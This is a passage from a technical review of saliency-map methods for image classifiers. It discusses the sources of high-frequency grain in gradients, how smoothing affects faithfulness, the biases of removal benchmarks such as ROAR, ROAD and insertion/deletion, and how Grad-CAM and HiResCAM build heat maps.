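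In the same study, Muzellec and colleagues found strong evidence that max-pooling causes much of the grain. They followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, layer by layer, and found that its high-frequency detail jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, so training was not responsible. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the detail considerably. VGG-16 gave similar results, and its max-pooling added less detail with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2. Some grain remained even with average-pooling, possibly because of strides elsewhere in the network.

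The grain also appears in an untrained network, so it is not something the network learned. It still reflects how the trained network computes its answer, because a layer that discards three values out of four does so both before and after training. Swapping in average-pooling produces a different function, and the smoothness of that function's gradient is not evidence that the original gradient was wrong.

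### The size of FORGrad's gains

The best cut-off differs between networks and between saliency methods, so Muzellec and colleagues tuned it for each combination. They chose the value that maximized the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 images, then reported this difference for 1,280 others. On ResNet50, filtering raised the raw gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE still scored highest, at 0.41, but it took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one second. SmoothGrad's improvement fits the earlier point that averaging over noisy images and filtering across pixels remove different things.

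On the vision transformer, filtering raised the score of the raw gradient only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, it lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. A third measure, which correlates pixel scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed on ResNet50. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure towards fine-grained maps.

The combined score does not show an important difference between its two parts, so the table lists them separately for ResNet50, in a version of the test that replaces missing pixels with random noise. VarGrad and SquareGrad are variants of SmoothGrad that use the variance and the average square of the noisy gradients, respectively.

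| Method | Insertion (higher is better), before → after filtering | Deletion (lower is better), before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| VarGrad | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
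| SquareGrad | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 |

Insertion improved for six of the seven methods, while deletion improved for only one and got worse for five. The filtered maps were better at choosing pixels that let the network recognize the object, but not at choosing pixels whose removal would most impair recognition. A plausible reason is that a smooth map restores coherent patches, which look more like parts of a photograph than scattered dots. Removal scores can favour blurry maps for that reason alone, and here the tuning selected for the same score. The insertion gains are real, but they are weak evidence that the detail removed by filtering was false.

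### Removing the checkerboard from the network

Herdt and colleagues instead replaced the layers that cause the pattern. They substituted two ordinary convolutions with a smooth downsampling step between them for each strided convolution except the network's first, and trained these to reproduce the original layer's output. The modified ResNet50 classified ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as the original (76.05% against 76.15%), and its saliency maps had a lower total variation.

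Yet for maps that Herdt and colleagues computed at hidden layers with DeepLift, a relative of the gradient, deletion scores got worse, rising by an average of 11.8%, while insertion scores improved by 2.14%. They suggest that the original network's strides make it give some pixels more weight than others, so it relies on fewer pixels. If that is right, two networks can give nearly the same answers while using the pixels differently, and the checkerboard accurately reflected how the original network used them.

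They also tried a repair that leaves the network unchanged and alters only how the gradient is calculated. At each strided layer, it shifts the gradient by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally, then averages the shifted versions with the original. To see what kind of network would normally have such gradients, they made the corresponding change to the network's forward calculation. ResNet34's accuracy dropped from 73.29% to 53.25%, and ResNet50's from 76.15% to 73.00%. For ResNet34 in particular, the tidier gradient therefore belongs to a very different classifier from the one users want explained.

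### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, assume the opposite, that the grain reflects the network. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that these sharp transitions in the function appear as high-frequency detail in the map.

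To measure that detail, they define the *expected frequency* of a map:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is a wave's frequency, or fineness, and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency, so EF is the average frequency weighted by power. A map with 80% of its power at frequency 2 and 20% at frequency 10 has an EF of 3.6. Before the calculation, the pixel scores are replaced with their ranks so that a few extreme values cannot dominate.

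They then trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. In place of ReLU they used softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off ReLU's corner and approaches ReLU as β grows. The EF of the raw gradient increased with β on average across Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), which supports their account. However, to keep the networks comparable, they stopped training at modest accuracies, such as 60% on Imagenette.

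The second measure is the *explanation gap*, which compares the gradients of the original function f and the surrogate g that an explanation method implicitly uses:

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx

In the earlier example, f and its smoothed version never differ by more than 0.1, but the squared difference between their slopes averages about 12.5 over whole cycles of the ripple. Functions with similar outputs can therefore have very different gradients. For most methods nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the absolute difference between the EF of the raw gradient and the EF of the finished map. The table gives their measurements, multiplied by 10,000.

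| Network | EF of the raw gradient | Gap for SmoothGrad | Gap for Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU (Imagenette) | 0.390 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| The same design with softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. SmoothGrad removed a lot of detail from the ReLU network and very little from the softplus network, which had less to remove.

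A large gap shows that a method has changed the character of the map, but a small gap does not show that the map is faithful, because EF ignores location. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the proxy's insensitivity to shifts an advantage, but it means that moving a whole heat map from the dog to the empty lawn beside it leaves the gap unchanged. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the measure treats the raw gradient as the right target and can't be used to test whether it is.

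The theory linking sharp transitions to grain also has limits. It approximates neural networks with simpler mathematical objects called kernels, and Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that this approximation may be misleading in places. They trained two vision transformers, one with ReLU and one with a smoother activation called GELU. The GELU network had a slightly higher EF (0.248 against 0.239), although the theory predicts a lower one.

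### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts of where the grain comes from are compatible. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), max-pooling adds sharp transitions to a network's function in the same way that ReLU units do. Muzellec and colleagues reduced the grain by changing the pooling, and Mehrpanah and colleagues by changing the activation function. Neither experiment excludes the other cause. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, increases high-frequency detail.

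Sharp transitions cannot fully explain rough gradients, however. The strided filter in the example by Herdt and colleagues is linear, so its output contains no sharp transitions, yet its gradient is a grid of dots. Roughness across pixels is therefore a different property from roughness as pixel values change, although the two often occur together in trained networks.

The main disagreement is over whether the grain in gradient maps counts as noise. As with the artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi suppressed in their masks, this depends on which change to the image the reader has in mind. A smoothed gradient might well predict the effect of covering a dog's ears better than sensitivity to single pixels would. But a low-pass filter can remove the response to changes as small as the one that changed the panda's label to "busby".

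A third position is that the grain belongs to the model but does not help to explain a particular prediction. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, take this view of vision transformers, whose gradients often show a grid along the borders between patches. Much of this grid stays the same from image to image. DAVE therefore computes maps for slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image, reverses each movement and averages the maps. This keeps whatever moves with the object and blurs out any grid fixed to the frame. DAVE then averages over Gaussian noise, as SmoothGrad does. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid contributes to the model's overall behaviour, but remove it because it is uninformative about individual images. This is a clearer justification than calling the grid an artefact, though a user who wanted to know whether patch borders affect a diagnosis would need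 the unfiltered map.

DAVE also leaves out part of the gradient, because it treats each layer as a set of weights that depend on the input and holds those weights fixed when it computes the map. For f(x) = x², written as x times x, the "weight" at x = 3 is 3, while the true slope is 6. The weight times the input gives 9, which is the output, so this procedure accounts for how the output was put together, but it does not predict the effect of a small change in the input, which would also change the weight.

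### Training for smoother gradients

Another option is to change the network so that its raw gradient is smoother, as with the softplus networks. On Imagenette, their raw gradients had an EF of 0.202, compared with 0.390 for the ReLU network, and an explanation gap of zero because no surrogate was involved. However, when Mehrpanah and colleagues let training continue until it levelled off, the smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy.

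Whether softplus replaces ReLU before or after training affects whether the gradient explains the deployed network. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier finding that, in networks with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with softplus after training yields a network whose raw gradient approximates SmoothGrad on the original. The softplus network is then a surrogate, because the user still relies on the ReLU network's answers. If engineers train and deploy the softplus network itself, its gradient describes the system in use. The same would hold for SmoothGrad if the deployed classifier averaged its scores over noisy copies of each image, since SmoothGrad converges to that classifier's exact gradient as the number of samples grows.

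Wang and colleagues proposed a training penalty on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. In the many dimensions of an image, curvature differs by direction, and the penalty applies to the direction in which it is greatest:

training loss + β × s × (largest curvature)

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and s brings the two terms to a similar scale. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces and has no curvature within a piece, so they used an approximation based on the training loss, which does curve. In their experiments, the penalty made gradient maps harder to manipulate and did not significantly reduce accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why a stable map need not look smooth. For a one-layer model H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H is a curve, the gradient is always w multiplied by a number. A gentler curve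 makes that number vary less from image to image, but the map will still be speckled if the weights are.

Bhusal and colleagues' own method, *feature-map smoothing*, blurs the activations inside the network during both training and inference. A small block near the network's input blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations, so it supplements the fine detail rather than simply deleting it. They combined the method with adversarial training. The table shows their results on Imagenette.

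| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Removal score of the raw gradient (higher is better) | Instability of the raw gradient (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.19 | 2.77 |

Instability here means how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's output. Adversarial training increased instability compared with ordinary training, and the smoothing block reversed most of that increase. Under random noise in the image, however, the smoothed network had the most stable maps of the three.

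The removal score rose from 0.13 to 0.19, but the two scores come from different networks. The increase could mean that the gradient identified the pixels that matter more accurately, or that the new network was easier to disrupt by removing pixels. Results on other data were mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, smoothing raised the score of the raw gradient from 0.21 to 0.23 but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.31 to 0.28.

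A network trained in this way has a smoother gradient without any filtering, and that gradient describes exactly how the network responds to small changes. Whether the network is worth using depends on how much accuracy it loses. On Imagenette, its accuracy was almost 30 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, mostly because of the adversarial training. Its gradient also can't explain decisions that an earlier network has already made. A hospital that wanted to know why its old classifier had missed a tumour would still have to examine that classifier's grainy gradient.

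## Why removal benchmarks favour blurry maps

Removal tests can give a blurry map a good score for its shape alone. The top-ranked pixels of a smooth map lie together in solid patches, and removing a patch usually harms recognition more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, whether or not the network relied on that patch. Much of the evidence that smoothing makes saliency maps more faithful comes from these tests, including FORGrad's gains on insertion.

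### Removing pixels and retraining

An ordinary deletion test shows a network images with holes in them. A network trained on whole photographs has never seen such images, so its accuracy may fall because they look strange rather than because they lack the evidence it needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a new network on the damaged images:

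1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image and replace the top share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy is a better score, because it suggests that the map found the pixels with the most information.

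Retraining greatly affects how much accuracy a network loses when inputs are removed. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. They also built a dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative and removed the uninformative ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features.

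The table shows some of their results on Food 101, a collection of food photographs. A network trained on the unaltered photographs was 84.5% accurate.

| How pixels were ranked | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Raw gradient | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| SquareGrad | 64.8% | 8.3% |
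| VarGrad | 67.4% | 15.7% |

The raw gradient did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did even worse, despite needing 15 gradients per image. SquareGrad and VarGrad used the same number of gradients and did far better. SquareGrad averages the squares of the noisy gradients and VarGrad takes their variance, so their scores differ only by the square of the mean gradient. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while SquareGrad and VarGrad both give it 9.

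Ignoring signs accounts for part of the improvement, but squaring a single gradient helped only slightly. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods "appear to remove whole objects", while the others removed pixels that were more scattered. They left explaining the improvement to future work.

### Filling the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that a retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that an accurate map highlights erases the object, but the hole still shows which side it was on. The retrained network stays accurate, so the map gets a worse score than it deserves. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network that saw only the pattern of removed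 pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours weighted twice as heavily as the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. With pixels filled in this way, methods ranked in much the same order with and without retraining. ROAD skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

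Changing how removed pixels were replaced also changed how the methods ranked. Rong and colleagues compared integrated gradients with its SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad versions. When they replaced the top-ranked pixels with a fixed colour and retrained, the SmoothGrad version came last. When they filled in those pixels from neighbouring ones instead, the SmoothGrad version came first, and the SquareGrad and VarGrad versions came third and fourth. SmoothGrad's poor results in the 2018 study may therefore be partly due to the fixed colour, although that study used other datasets.

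Filling from neighbours, however, restores scattered pixels better than a solid block. In a row of seven pixels with brightness 0, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3, 0, each gap can be filled with the average of the nearest remaining pixels on either side. If the second, fourth and sixth pixels are missing, the repaired row is 0, 2.5, 5, 5, 5, 2.5, 0, which is close to the original. If the third, fourth and fifth are missing, it is 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, and the peak is lost. Scattered gaps are easy to repair because neighbouring pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89.

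### Random pixels and random blocks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of the removed region's shape alone. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs in CUB-200, a dataset covering 200 bird species. Neither choice used any information about a network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

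| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| One random block | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Removing a block covering a tenth of the image lowered accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels at random. By ROAR's standard, the random block is therefore a much better explanation than the random pixels, even though it gives no information about the model.

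### Blurring a finished map

If ROAR rewards patches, blurring a map should improve its score even when the blur has no access to the network. Song and colleagues proved that a filter of this kind cannot add information about the model:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here X is the image, A is the original map, Ã is the filtered map, and Z is the network together with the explanation method. The symbol I denotes mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a case of the *data processing inequality*. The filter receives only the map, so if two networks produce the same map for an image, the filtered maps cannot be used to tell the networks apart either.

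The inequality does not show what happens to the ROAR score, so Song and colleagues tested nine kinds of map, including baselines, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They applied either a light Gaussian blur or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest in the surrounding three-by-three square. They then removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, giving 81 comparisons for each filter and benchmark.

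| Benchmark | Gaussian blur improved the score | Maximum filter improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts give the direction of each change but not its size, and some changes were small. The comparisons are also not independent, since they reuse the same datasets and maps. Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. The gains were largest on CUB-200. Only Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its coarse maps are already smooth and a light blur changes them little.

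Across the unfiltered maps, lower total variation (TV) also went with better ROAR scores. A linear fit to TV explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of the input removed. This correlation could arise without a bias in the benchmark if the more faithful methods also produced smoother maps. The blurring experiments are stronger evidence because they change the smoothness of a given map.

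In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that their detailed maps scored slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method that produces smooth maps when tested on CIFAR-10. They suspected that smoothness caused the gap, so they smoothed their own maps, and the gap disappeared.

Papers still use ROAD as evidence of faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites its ROAD results in support of its own method and describes the benchmark as "leakage-aware". *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region, and also compares methods on ROAD. Making holes harder to detect addresses leakage, but Song and colleagues' results show that blurring still gives maps an advantage.

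### A counterexample with two pixels

Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which a filter destroys all the information in a map and improves its ROAR score. Each image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct label is the value of the first pixel. Depending on Z, the map is (2, 1) half the time, which ranks the first pixel higher, and (1, 2) the other half, which ranks the second pixel higher. ROAR then sets the higher-ranked pixel to 0.

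If the map is (1, 2), the first pixel remains and shows the label, but if the map is (2, 1), only the irrelevant pixel remains. The retrained network's input does not always show which pixel is missing. The network is most accurate if it outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), which can occur only if the label is 1, and 0 for every other input. It is then wrong only when the label is 1 and the first pixel is missing, so its accuracy is 75%.

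Suppose a filter replaces the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.1. The result is always (3, 2.9), so the filtered map is the same whatever Z is. ROAR then removes the first pixel every time. The remaining pixel is unrelated to the label, so accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score.

This proves that such an improvement is possible, but not that it is typical. If the filter instead subtracted 0.1 from the first score, ROAR would always remove the second pixel and the retrained network would be right every time, which is the worst possible result on the benchmark.

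The example also shows that ROAR measures what the removed pixels reveal about the label, which may differ from what the original network used. If a badly trained network relied on the second pixel, (1, 2) would be the correct explanation, but ROAR would penalize that map for leaving the first pixel in place. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. They argued that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, but the random blocks show why this inference is unsafe.

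### Losing information and gaining accuracy

None of this proves that blurring makes maps less faithful. A map can lose information and become more accurate, as when averaging neighbouring pairs recovered the true scores exactly by cancelling errors. Reversing the order of a map's scores loses no information, because anyone could reverse them back, but it makes the map useless by ranking the most important pixels last. In the inequality of Song and colleagues, Z also includes the explanation method, so a blur that made maps from two methods look alike would lose information about which method produced them, without necessarily losing any about the network.

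A map may therefore score better after blurring because the blur corrected errors in the ranking or because the benchmark rewarded the patches. The random blocks show that the second effect exists and can be large, since they contained no estimate for a blur to correct. They do not show how much this effect contributed to each of the 76 improvements. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's TV alongside its ROAR score so that readers can see when a winning method is also the smoothest.

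Tests with a known answer avoid some of this ambiguity. *AttributionLab* (2023) used a controlled setting where the experimenters knew which pixels contributed to the output. Integrated gradients found nearly all of these pixels and marked few others. Grad-CAM marked many pixels that did not contribute, which *AttributionLab* attributes to blurring when the method enlarges its coarse map. The ranking was reversed in the ROAR test by Zhang and colleagues, where removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy, but removing those chosen by Grad-CAM did.

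Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, also call the lack of a known answer a key shortcoming of ROAR. They built images with a handwritten digit in one half, chosen at random, and an uninformative patch in the other. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The experiment establishes where the information is in the images, but not whether a gradient that highlights the patch is misleading or correctly shows that the network responds to it.

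### Insertion and deletion without retraining

Song and colleagues expect the problem to extend to tests without retraining, but they tested only ROAR and ROAD. A map's shape seems to affect its scores on the two standard tests in opposite directions. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both tests on 3,000 ImageNet images. The table shows their results for ResNet50.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
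|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 | 0.278 |
| Raw gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 |

Of these five methods, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, and integrated gradients has the reverse. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a spread-out map does better on insertion because it also restores secondary evidence, while a map that picks out the important regions sharply does better on deletion. Scattered holes can also disrupt the predictions of a network that wasn't trained on images with such holes, as the drop to 0.5% accuracy after random removal showed. Speckled maps may therefore score better on deletion for a reason that has as little to do with faithfulness as ROAR's bias towards patches.

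Smoothing often has the effects expected from these biases. FORGrad mostly improved insertion but not deletion. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), the study of checkerboards by Herdt and colleagues, averaging shifted gradients without changing the network improved insertion by 0.84% and worsened deletion by 16.2%.

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) warned that insertion alone would not identify blurry masks, and recommended considering the insertion and deletion scores together. Many researchers now combine them by subtracting deletion from insertion, but this does not balance the two biases. In the table, insertion scores differ by up to 0.41 and deletion scores by only 0.07, so the combined score ranks the methods in the same order as insertion does.

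### The choice of replacement

The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 saliency methods with 11 replacements, including solid colours, noise and local averages. The methods' deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement.

Even in a linear model, which pixel matters more can depend on how the pixels are changed. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second matters more by this test. But adding the same amount of noise to either pixel changes the output three times as much for the first. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best methods for deletion with zeros, while the raw gradient and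 SmoothGrad are best with uniform noise. Han and colleagues saw a similar split in their life-expectancy network.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as evidence that they are reliable. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so about 80% of the score came from images unlike the network's training data. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards maps that make the image resemble the training data again in as few steps as possible, which would help explain why maps with coherent patches score well.

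More natural replacements can leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model asked to replace the background may fill it with more snow, and the correct map will appear wrong. Picard and colleagues found that the existing replacements they tested either left information behind or produced unfamiliar images. They proposed an image optimized to produce no activation in the network's second-to-last layer, which gave a better compromise.

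Some researchers use several replacements. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports deletion with both black and blurred pixels, arguing that agreement between them is more informative than either score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, which is convenient but hides any disagreement.

### Maps optimized for the score

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness well, the best map would be the one that scored best on them. In October 2026, Møller and colleagues described Ra-NEM, a small network that learns to produce maps that score well on these tests. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.455 for the best existing method (measured on three of the four) and 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE ranked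 first. Møller and colleagues suggest that a bias towards coherent regions may suit convolutional networks such as VGG16 but make it harder to explain networks that process images in patches. If so, whether smoothness helps depends on the network as well as the test.

Ra-NEM's score on the ConvNeXt network was 0.43, 0.47 or 0.26, depending on whether the removed pixels were replaced with noise, black or blur, but it scored better than RISE and integrated gradients with all three. Its maps also changed when Møller and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, so they do not merely outline the object. They could still exploit a quirk of the trained network to get a high score.

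Zhang and McMillan showed that such exploitation is possible by optimizing a separate map for each image to maximize the insertion score, without any smoothness penalty. On ResNet50 the insertion score rose to 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but the deletion score was worse than that of any other method they tested. The maps were fragmented, not blurry. When Zhang and McMillan started from an all-black image instead of a photograph, the optimization made ResNet50 classify the image as the requested class 97.1% of the time. A black image contains no evidence of any class, so the evidence must have come from the pattern created by the masking process.

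They then tested whether the high scores depended on the same internal features as the original prediction. For each photograph, they switched off the channels that most supported the network's answer and repeated the insertion test. The optimized maps kept 82% of their score on ResNet50, while maps from existing methods kept between 38% and 46%. With the optimized maps, the network was therefore reaching the same answer largely through different internal features.

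Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, is itself a regularizer. It blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. In its strictest form, it reduced the insertion score on ResNet50 from 0.849 to 0.590, but the maps became coherent and the black-image trick worked only 0.1% of the time. The constraint therefore lowered the score while bringing the explanation closer to the original computation. However, the channel test uses that computation as its standard, and a similar test on a vision transformer did not separate the exploitative maps from those of two established methods. Zhang and McMillan add that filling holes as ROAD does might limit the exploit, which they demonstrated only with black, blurred and solid-colour replacements.

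## Enlarging coarse heat maps

Grad-CAM's maps look smooth because software enlarges them from a coarse grid, with no separate blurring step. ResNet50 reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of seven by seven cells at its last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM computes one score for each cell. Software then stretches those 49 scores over the photograph, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

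### From 49 scores to a heat map

The last layer has many channels, each of which is a seven-by-seven grid of activations. Let A^k be the grid for channel k, with rows u and columns v, and let y be the class score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, give the calculation. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each channel's cells to get a weight for the channel:

α_k = (1/49) × Σ_uv ∂y/∂A^k_uv

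It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

To lay the map over the photograph, the software needs a value for every pixel. *Nearest-neighbour interpolation* copies a cell's score to all the pixels beneath it. *Bilinear interpolation* assigns the score to the centre of the cell and blends between centres according to distance. Suppose a two-by-two grid has a score of 1 in the upper left cell and 0 in the others. Enlarging it to four by four pixels gives these two pictures:

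| Pixel row | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.56, 0.19, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.19, 0.06, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first picture shows a block with hard edges. The second shows a bright area that fades into cells whose score was 0. Its four pixels in the upper left cell also range from 1 down to 0.56, although the grid had only one score for that cell.

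Most Grad-CAM software enlarges coarse heat maps with bilinear interpolation, which makes them look smooth. Wall and colleagues consider a blocky enlargement arguably more faithful to the network's structure, but the smooth one easier to interpret. They enlarged the same final-layer maps both ways for six networks and scored them on insertion and deletion tests. On ResNet50, the blocky maps did better on insertion (0.789 against 0.760) and worse on deletion (0.352 against 0.320, where lower is better). Across the six networks, the blocky maps did better on insertion in four and worse on deletion in five. No difference exceeded 0.05, so the choice barely affects these scores, although it greatly changes how the maps look.

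### The pixels behind a cell

Both kinds of interpolation place a cell's score on the pixels directly beneath it. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But a cell's *receptive field*, the input area that can influence it, is usually much larger than the square it covers. Each output of a filter three pixels wide depends on a span of three pixels, and if a second such filter is applied to those outputs, each of its outputs depends on a span of five. Strides and pooling make the area grow much faster.

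*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) examines classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples and enlarge the resulting similarity map to show where a match occurred. In most of the networks that earlier work used, each cell of the map depended on every pixel of the image, so a bright cell in the upper left could reflect something in the lower right.

The assumption still has some basis, because the middle of a cell's receptive field has more paths to the cell than the edge does. With two layers of three-pixel filters whose weights are all equal, the five pixels in the field influence the cell in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1. Trained weights need not follow this pattern. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes a remedy during training that covers regions of the image according to a similarity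 map, runs the network again and compares the two results. This steers the network towards prototypical parts that depend on local evidence, but it can't correct the maps of a network already in use.

### Averaging gradients over the grid

Grad-CAM's heat map can also be wrong before it is enlarged. Suppose a network has one channel with two cells, whose activations are 1 and 2, and its class score is three times the first activation minus the second. The gradients are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by this average, which gives the cells scores of 1 and 2. The second cell gets the higher score even though it lowered the class score.

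HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

map = ReLU(Σ_k ∂y/∂A^k ⊙ A^k)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, the products are 3 and −2, which add up to the class score, and the finished map is 3, 0. Draelos and Carin proved that the products always add up to the class score, apart from a constant, if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. If several such layers follow, neither method has this guarantee.

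ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each channel over the grid before their final layer, so each channel's gradient is the same in every cell and the two methods give identical maps. Averaging the gradients therefore doesn't change the heat map for a standard ResNet50.

Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce different maps, then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For all 20 classes of object, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder. For 18 classes, they more often called it better focused on the object, although HiResCAM was the method that explained this network exactly. In chest scans explained with another network, Grad-CAM made it look as if the network based lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

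### A network that can't see part of the image

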